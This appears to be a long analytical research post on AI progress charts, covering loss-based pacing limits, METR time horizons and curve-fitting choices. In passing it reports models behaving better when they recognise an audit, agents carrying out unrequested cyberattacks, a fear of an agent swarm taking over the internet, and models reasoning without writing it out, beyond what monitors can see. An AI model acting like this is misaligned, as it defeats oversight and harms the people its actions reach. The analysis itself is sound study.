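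Some of the drop may come from how OpenAI measured it. The company used a fixed sample of its own code and admits that the sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change.

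Pachocki extended the curve and expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. If the loss keeps falling at the recent pace, OpenAI will enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range in early 2027. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would get there between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Anyone could date and check this forecast as long as OpenAI keeps publishing its loss. The prediction about capabilities is harder to check because Pachocki did not know what they would be, so almost any impressive new result could count as a success.

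Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He chose loss partly because it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It could also signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a company can measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he also named four problems with the proposal, including that nobody knows how low loss can go.

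Loss per token can't be compared directly across companies that use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts each word into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a word is 1.2. Its loss per token is 1.2 if the tokenizer keeps the word whole and 0.4 if it cuts the word into three, though the model is no better. OpenAI staff replied that the figures are easy to adjust, which is probably true if companies share enough data.

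### Same loss, different ability

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as a basis for limits.

Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's evidence is that some models with almost the same loss have very different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so readers can compare losses only between models from the same company.

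| Model | Company | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A rule blocking models below a certain loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

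The scores are Anthropic's own, and all the news reports that repeat them took them from Kaplan. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public can use them. This makes comparisons between the companies unreliable but hardly affects comparisons within one company. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, more than twice the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so an error of a few points would not make loss a good measure of ability. The 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is much weaker evidence.

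Anthropic's newer models are another, less clear-cut example. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4.

The table also gives some evidence for Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came before OpenAI applied large-scale reinforcement learning to its mainstream models, and neither was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Loss can therefore be a fair guide to scores when models have similar later training, but a poor one when their later training differs a lot. A company forecasting its own next model knows what later training it plans, but regulators and chart readers usually don't.

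Kaplan's second drawback is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to manipulate it. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its loss to look worse than it is. It could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or evaluate the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this would cost the company much, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a capability score look worse, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen and colleagues, who favour limits on loss but think other ways of slowing development are better, say a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a high loss because it would predict ordinary text badly.

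The third drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is less safe. Four Claude models that went through later training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misbehaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, and the scores improved as the pretrained models got stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary. The best-scoring model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to the test. OpenAI is concerned that stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, because it found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning.

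### Why didn't capability scores speed up as well?

If loss fell four to ten times faster after early 2026, one would expect scores on broad capability tests to start rising faster at about the same time. METR found no such speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own similar index.

Anthropic's curve only partly resolves the puzzle. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so the same recent progress looks like a bigger acceleration at OpenAI.

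The published figures give even more reason for caution about Anthropic's acceleration. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 in September it fell to 0.243, again about 0.02 a year. The pace doubles only if the line ends with an unreleased model, such as the November one with a loss of 0.225. Most of the older points are dated by release, which usually comes some time after a model is finished, so ending the line with an unreleased model makes the recent slope steeper. Seven months is also a short period for estimating a yearly rate.

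On 5 December METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation for the discrepancy. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length, check an answer and try again. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Both capability indices allow flexible use of output tokens, so both also reflect this kind of progress.

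A simplified example shows how a straight line could hide the change. Suppose the index rises 10 points a year. In 2024 and 2025, 8 of those points come from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. In 2026 the shares swap. The loss falls much faster that year, but the index keeps rising at the same rate. On this account, a forecaster who extended only the loss curve would have expected too little from 2024 and 2025 and too much from 2026.

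The hypothesis is plausible and fits Kaplan's examples, since o1 and o3 gained their points with hardly any change in loss. But METR's notes go through less review than its research reports, and the three researchers present it only as a possible explanation. Nobody has yet measured the use of tokens separately, so it would also be easy to make the two kinds of progress add up to a straight line after the fact.

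Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has some indirect evidence that much of the progress came from using extra attempts and tokens well. Three of its four measures of ability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests a different reason for the WeirdML result, that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work of this kind. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. A more direct test would be to run OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a tight limit on output. If the METR researchers are right, scores under that limit should have been nearly flat until early 2026 and then risen quickly.

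## Who argues from AI trend charts, and for what?

On 25 February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, citing METR, told the US Senate that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every seven months. He then said he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centres. Sanders did not mention in the speech (Congressional Record, 2026) that the doubling applies to tasks on which AI fails half the time, or that the tasks are mostly software.

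His figure was also out of date. The forum post *METR time horizons* had pointed out that METR's January update showed a much faster pace since 2024. Leaving out the success rate made AI look more capable than it was, but using the old doubling time made its progress look slower. Sanders probably just took the best-known figure, since someone looking for the most alarming one would have used the new doubling time.

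Sanders also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and concluded that it would have 100 times the impact. But ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is 100 times the change per year and only ten times the change in total. Both tens are also Hassabis's guesses, so the 100 is a guess too.

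Sanders's argument for a ban depended on what AI would do to jobs. He cited his own report, released as the ranking member of the Senate committee that covers labour, which found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years. METR's chart doesn't measure jobs, so it can't support that figure. Sanders relied instead on predictions by company heads, such as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders conceded that these people might be exaggerating, but thought the Senate should listen. He also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI was only "a few years" from being better than humans at essentially everything. He left out Amodei's condition that the exponential continue, which Amodei had said was not certain.

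Sanders had no AI product to sell, but the speech served his long-running political case against billionaires, several of whom he named. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill a month later. It would halt new data centres until national safeguards protect safety, workers, electricity prices and the environment, and would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without such safeguards. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), doesn't mention the doubling time and relies on AI leaders' own statements that they would like to slow down.

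### Company leaders: more money, or more time

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used trends to argue for investment. In *Three Observations* (2025) he wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He added that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

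Logarithmic growth is a reason to be careful with money, because each equal step in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the one before. Paying for further steps makes sense only if their value grows about as fast as their cost. The argument therefore depends on the claim about value as its linking assumption, and Altman cited no measurement for it. For cost, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is several times more than his own rule predicts, but OpenAI chooses the price, which can fall faster than the cost. OpenAI also needs the investment that Altman was recommending.

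Altman's later predictions gave dates but cited no measured trends. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and expected systems that can work out new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He didn't specify how many insights or which tasks. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* reports a bolder claim from December 2026, that one year of AI-assisted science could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. Altman added that computing power and institutions would limit this, and that new drugs would still have to go through trials. The claim can't be checked, because there is no unit for a year of scientific progress.

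*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, uses a similar curve to argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic said it would probably slow down too if its rivals verifiably did.

The essay's first evidence is METR's trend, which it describes as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own". According to a footnote, METR's measure uses a 50% success rate, and the trend looks the same at 80%. The growth rate does look the same, but the tasks are much shorter. By Kwa and colleagues' estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only two or three hours at 80%. The essay's own examples also show growth slowing. They go from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time was 2.7 months in the first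 year and four months in the second. Three models from one company prove little about the trend, but most readers would notice only that the numbers were rising.

Anthropic published many of its own caveats, usually some way after the claims they qualify. Near the top, the essay says that engineers now ship eight times as much code as before. Further down, it says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The essay also reports that Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step than a human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had selected only cases where the researcher took a wrong turn. A footnote reports that when the human's move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

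The essay acknowledges that its exponential curves could turn out to be S-curves, but calls a stall unlikely because "We have not yet seen that curve bend". The early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the lack of a bend so far is weak evidence that none is coming.

In September Amodei went further, calling on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, but he put no number on the change. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

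That extrapolation assumes that AI becomes more capable while remaining about as misaligned, meaning as prone to pursue things its makers don't want. Amodei acknowledged this assumption, but it may not hold. Kaplan, his chief science officer, later published preliminary audit scores in which misbehaviour fell as pretraining got stronger. Amodei's proposal doesn't depend entirely on the curve, though. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them, and that current models make the extra time useful.

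Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to on its own, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating globally. Days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to measure these things too. Anthropic's post opens by saying that AI systems are becoming "exponentially more powerful", but none of its three metrics measures how powerful they are. Other companies could still adopt the metrics, and publishing the figures repeatedly would be more useful to the public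 than calling progress exponential.

Outside evidence on the acceleration arrived in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which is METR's central estimate for well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

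METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, which supports Amodei. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which fits its call for a slowdown. The redactions also protect its trade secrets.

Anthropic's commercial position gives critics another reason for suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the June essay came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Some sceptics read such warnings as a way to advertise powerful products and attract rules that suit the company. A steep curve appeals to investors, and a slowdown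 that binds every company would harm a leading one less than pausing alone would. But a real slowdown would also cost Anthropic money. Whether progress has sped up can be judged from METR's data but not from Anthropic's motives, and so far the data point to a speedup of uncertain size.

### From longer tasks to "1000 times as capable"

Journalists often change what the trend means when they put it into everyday words. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished from The New York Times, says that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research but omits that the standard is 50% success. Thompson (2026) tries to correct such misreadings in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* but makes one too. The newsletter Understanding AI explains METR's method well but then uses METR's hours to compare how hard the tasks are.

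The academic paper *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest, extending METR's seven-month doubling trend for another six years.

| Who | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | "the length of tasks AI can complete" | no success rate, no mention of software |
| Anthropic | tasks models "can reliably complete" | 50% success becomes reliability |
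| New York Times, in The Star | tasks an agent could "complete reliably" | the same, with no footnote |
| Thompson | "ability to do complex and useful tasks" | length becomes ability |
| Coast FM | "getting twice as good" | length becomes quality |
| Understanding AI | 5,400 times "harder" | length becomes difficulty |
| O'Neill and colleagues | "over 1000 times as capable" | length becomes capability |

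The arithmetic behind the last row is correct. Six years is a little over ten doublings of seven months, which multiplies task length by about 1,250. If a model can now do one-hour tasks with 80% success, the success rate O'Neill and colleagues used, its successor in six years could do tasks that take about seven and a half working months. That would be a major advance, but an engineer who can finish a seven-month project isn't 1,000 times as capable as one who can finish an hour's work.

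The paper's projection makes AI in 2030 about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But the paper also cites a test of general intelligence on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, about twice as much. Both comparisons can be true, because "times as capable" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace, the same method would make AI about 260,000 times as capable in six years.

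O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. METR adds that, for very long horizons, different reasonable ways of extending its set of tasks could produce quite different trends. O'Neill and colleagues call for caps on resource use, for treating AI as a commons and for an economy that no longer aims at growth. They work on post-growth economics, so a frightening projection helps their cause. But their argument about growth doesn't depend on the projection. If companies competing for profit neglect safety, that is a problem whether AI becomes ten times or 1,000 times as capable.

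### What sceptics leave out

Sceptics mostly use the charts to urge calm. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, praised the tasks behind METR's original chart as potentially very valuable but called it "misguided" to predict the abilities of future AI from the graph. Marcus said he had seen no tweet that even considered whether a trend in software might not apply to other kinds of thinking.

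Marcus was right about the tweets, but his conclusion went too far. A forecaster could use the graph to predict software horizons without claiming anything about the rest of human thought, though a forecast based on the seven-month trend would have been too low.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called naive extrapolation the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that weighs eight pounds at birth and doubles its weight every five months would weigh a trillion pounds before its sixteenth birthday. The warning is fair, but the example works because everyone knows roughly how much adults weigh. It doesn't show whether AI is early in its growth or near its limit.

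The slogan that every exponential becomes a sigmoid has the same weakness. It is probably true of anything that uses up physical resources, but without a date or a ceiling it can't be proved wrong. Someone who said it about Moore's law in 1970 would have waited more than 40 years for the bend. By the test applied to optimists, the slogan is persuasion until the speaker adds a date, a level and a probability. Sceptics who use it also assume that the ceiling is low enough to make today's worries unnecessary, but they rarely defend that assumption.

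Sceptics can also gain credibility from having predicted a different trend correctly. The blogger Noah Smith published Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and introduced Naam as a futurist who had predicted the solar and battery revolutions long before they were widely understood. That record is a good reason to read Naam, but skill at forecasting solar panel prices may not help much in judging whether AI can speed up its own development.

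The sceptics' favourite number also comes from METR. In its 2025 randomised trial, developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% slower. The New York Times article describes sceptics using the trial as evidence that claims about AI coding were overblown. The trial tested experienced programmers on projects they already knew well, with the tools of early 2025. Applying the result to AI coding in general assumes that it would be the same for other programmers and later tools. In early 2026 METR estimated that the effect was now probably a speedup of about 20%.

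The more lasting finding was that people misjudge how much AI helps them, by nearly 40 percentage points in this trial. In its June essay, Anthropic used the research as a reason to discount its staff's estimate that AI had quadrupled their output.

Few people on either side of the argument have publicly conceded a mistake, but one sceptic has. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* accused people who expected powerful AI before 2030 of looking for a straight line to justify that expectation. In 2026 its author added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!"

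### How much influence do the charts have?

Sanders cited METR's chart on the Senate floor, and both Anthropic and O'Neill and colleagues built projections on it. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told The New York Times that METR's time horizons had been "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley.

Showing that the chart changed a decision is much harder. The New York Times article says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". But it doesn't show that the chart caused any of this spending. Companies were already buying chips because of scaling laws, and they also had customers to serve.

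The article then says it may be only a slight exaggeration that the chart "is holding up the global stock market". It names no investor who traded because of the chart and no price that moved when METR published a result, and without such evidence the remark is a joke about the chart's fame. A researcher could look for price movements on METR's release dates, but new scores often come soon after new models, and the models also move prices.

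There is also little evidence for claims about the chart's effect on AI safety researchers. *How to game the METR plot* complains that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025" and that safety researchers made huge changes to their timelines and priorities because of them. The author calls this a suspicion based on many anecdotes. It may well be right, but a survey asking researchers what changed their minds would be better evidence.

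Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that people were "reading too much into the graph" METR publishes, in several ways. The magazine called it the most misunderstood graph in AI, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) praised the article as particularly nuanced. METR's researchers told The New York Times that they were not rooting for any outcome.

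METR has a stake too, because it depends on donations and was hiring heavily at the time, so the chart's fame helps it. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, and Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wants inside every leading AI company. Even so, its staff put numbers on the most dramatic reading of their chart, an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. Asked in spring 2026 for the probability that one would begin that year, they gave answers from less than 1% to around 10%.

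## How much do the choices of axis, dates and curve decide the message?

Sanders and most of the journalists changed the words around a chart. An analyst can also change a chart's message without misquoting anything, by choosing the axis scale, the start and end dates, and the type of curve to fit. Two honest people can make reasonable choices and still draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

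### One new model on three axes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. METR put their time horizons at about 5 and 12 hours. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Those ten weeks account for more than half of the progress since GPT-4 on a linear axis and about a sixth on a logarithmic one.

| Axis | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the gain since GPT-4 that came with Opus 4.6 |
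|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 0.07 | 5 | 12 | 59% |
| Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 | 0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 17% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126.2 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 17% |

A linear axis makes most of three years' progress seem to have happened over one winter, while a logarithmic axis or Epoch AI's index shows Opus 4.6 continuing a fairly steady rise.

The last two rows agree, but that doesn't prove they are right. METR and Epoch AI both fit S-shaped curves to turn test results into a measure of ability, so their scales share an assumption about what counts as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's chart therefore shows a statistical estimate, unlike Moore's law or the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which are based on physical measurements. The sensible axis depends on what the reader wants to know. Hours suit an employer asking how much work an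 AI could take over, and doublings suit someone asking whether the pace has changed.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

The choice of curve matters even more, because it decides what happens after the data end. Suppose that an exponential has reached the value e, and that a logistic curve with the same early growth has a ceiling K. The logistic curve's value is then

L = e / (1 + e/K)

and the share by which it falls below the exponential is

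(e − L) / e = (e/K) / (1 + e/K)

A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. When the curve is at 20% of its ceiling, it is 20% below the exponential.

| Exponential's value, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic curve's shortfall | Time to the inflection point, at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
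| 1% | 1% | 27 months |
| 12.5% | 11% | 12 months |
| 25% | 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 33% | 4 months |
| 100% | 50% | none |

At the inflection point, the logistic curve is at half its ceiling and the exponential has reached the full ceiling, so the two curves don't differ by a factor of two until then. METR's horizons for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so no one can detect a ceiling from a single measurement until about the inflection point.

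Many measurements help less than one might hope, because all the models attempt the same tasks and errors in the tasks affect several points at once. The analyst also has to fit the matching exponential to the same data, and a slightly gentler slope will absorb much of the shortfall.

For example, suppose AI progress will stall at tasks that take one working month, or 167 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would lie only about 10% below the exponential trend. At four months per doubling, the shortfall would take another 13 months to reach 50%. Until then, people who expect the stall and people who don't would be looking at practically the same chart.

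*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the outside reanalysis of METR's January 2026 data, shows how far apart the forecasts of equally good fits can be. Its author fitted four shapes of growth, which gave these average dates for two future horizons:

| Shape of growth | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
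| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

A commenter from METR objected that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. The author added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The author concluded that "Your priors rule here", meaning that the forecaster's earlier beliefs decide the date.

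### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve suited METR's data better than METR's own exponential. They used the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had said that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but the one they fitted put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

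Their curve also fitted the points much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's curve. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical miss was about 5 minutes for their curve and 18 for METR's. But the comparison depends heavily on measuring the misses in raw time.

Fitting a curve by minimising squared error in raw time favours curves that pass close to the last few points and gives little weight to the rest. A 20% miss for OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, is 22 minutes, while a 20% miss for GPT-4 is less than one minute. After squaring, the o3 miss counts about 750 times as much. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 30, but would be penalised no more than one that missed o3 by a minute. METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of time, where a 20% miss counts the same for every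 model.

The fitted S-curve probably has its inflection point in June 2025 because the fit depends mostly on the models released after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, about seven of the 15. Their horizons rise in roughly a straight line on an ordinary axis, and an S-curve is nearly straight around its middle, so the fit puts the middle among them. A curve with that inflection point that also passes near o3's 110 minutes has to level off at roughly three or four hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this forecast first in a list of wrong predictions that a trend would level off.

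Ge and colleagues gave most of these warnings themselves. They wrote that comparing the two errors "is not fair" because the fits minimise different losses, and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also said they aimed to show that the exponential forecast is fragile, and their argument for that is sound.

They also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They treated AI ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that companies add to it, each with its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially until the earliest one bends, grows more slowly while the others bend, and levels off after the last. In their fit, the base model's curve bent in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would bend in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

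So the whole disagreement is about whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer that, not the fit. One version of their two-part model used exponentials instead of S-curves. It had more adjustable parameters than METR's single exponential and could have nearly reproduced it, yet its squared error was eight times as large. They had fitted this version to the pass and fail results on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The error scores therefore reflect how they fitted each curve at least as much as which shape is right.

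The title became firmer as the paper moved towards publication. The February preprint's title is a question followed by "A Competing Hypothesis", while the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract hardly changed, and both versions say they do not offer a rigorous forecast. The new wording may be due to ICML taking position papers, which are supposed to argue for a view, separately from ordinary research. But someone who saw only the later title would think the data had settled the matter, whereas the preprint says it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone".

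### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Epoch AI took a better approach in April 2026. Its analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores available up to a certain date and measured how far each one missed the scores from the next six months. They then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. Extra parameters can always improve the fit to known data, but they help predict new data only if the curve has captured a real pattern.

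Three of the four measures sped up. For each of these, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. The analysts used logarithms for METR's horizons, so there the two lines mean a switch from one exponential to a faster one. The conclusion held whether they counted only record-setting models or all the main releases. Several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well, so the analysts could not say how fast growth is now.

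However, the choice of curves favoured continued growth, because none of the eight has a ceiling and most can only stay straight or bend upwards. Two could have shown a slowdown, because they allow a flatter line for recent models, but the recent line came out steeper. That is good evidence that progress had not slowed by spring 2026, but weak evidence about a later plateau, because an S-curve whose inflection point is two years away would predict the next six months almost exactly as well as an exponential.

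Analysts also make choices before they draw any trend line. In its March 2026 note on modelling, METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 in several defensible ways. The published figure was 12 hours. Excluding tasks whose details are public cut it to a little over 7. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed cut it to 9 hours, even though this could only raise the model's success rate. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and raised the 50% horizon. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

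The measures of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

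These choices can decide a headline. An estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 more than doubles the record set ten weeks earlier, while an estimate of 7 hours raises it by about half. The choices matter much less for the trend, because the gap between the two estimates is about three months of progress at the recent pace. METR concluded that estimates from reasonable modelling choices mostly fall within its wide error bars, and that the selection of tasks is the larger problem.

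### Choosing where the line starts and stops

The choice of dates can change a chart's message as much as the choice of curve. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 11 points a year. A chart made in April 2024 and starting at GPT-4 would have shown a rise of 1.3 points a year, which looks like a stall. The pace was about 7 points a year from April to October 2025, and 20 from November 2025 to April 2026. All of these rates are calculated correctly from the same table. But the margin of error on a score is often two or three points either way, so a pace measured over half a year may be mostly noise.

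Even the people who compile the index give different dates for its acceleration. In one analysis, Epoch AI puts the break in April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Another analysis divides the models by type instead of by date, and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models, which began in September 2024, and 6 for the rest, so the pace more than doubled. These dates suggest different causes for the acceleration, because no reasoning model was on sale in April 2024.

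### Did Anthropic speed up in October 2025?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic depends on a choice of dates, because it compares the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR's way of drawing the trend lines. Other ways gave a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

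METR gave two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are added. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

It matters whether the estimated speedup is close to two, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, read the evidence as showing that it already had. That reading is fair if the speedup is 1.9 or 2 but wrong if it is 1.4.

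Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from determining what caused the break. METR published a table describing what it had to leave out, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the break, but readers cannot check this. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

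In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart in several ways, worried that drawing trend lines on it "frames things strongly when the data could speak for itself". The new versions remove the lines, show only public models, or follow a single family of models. In one of them, the scores jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrive and then climb 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later raises that figure to 1.69.

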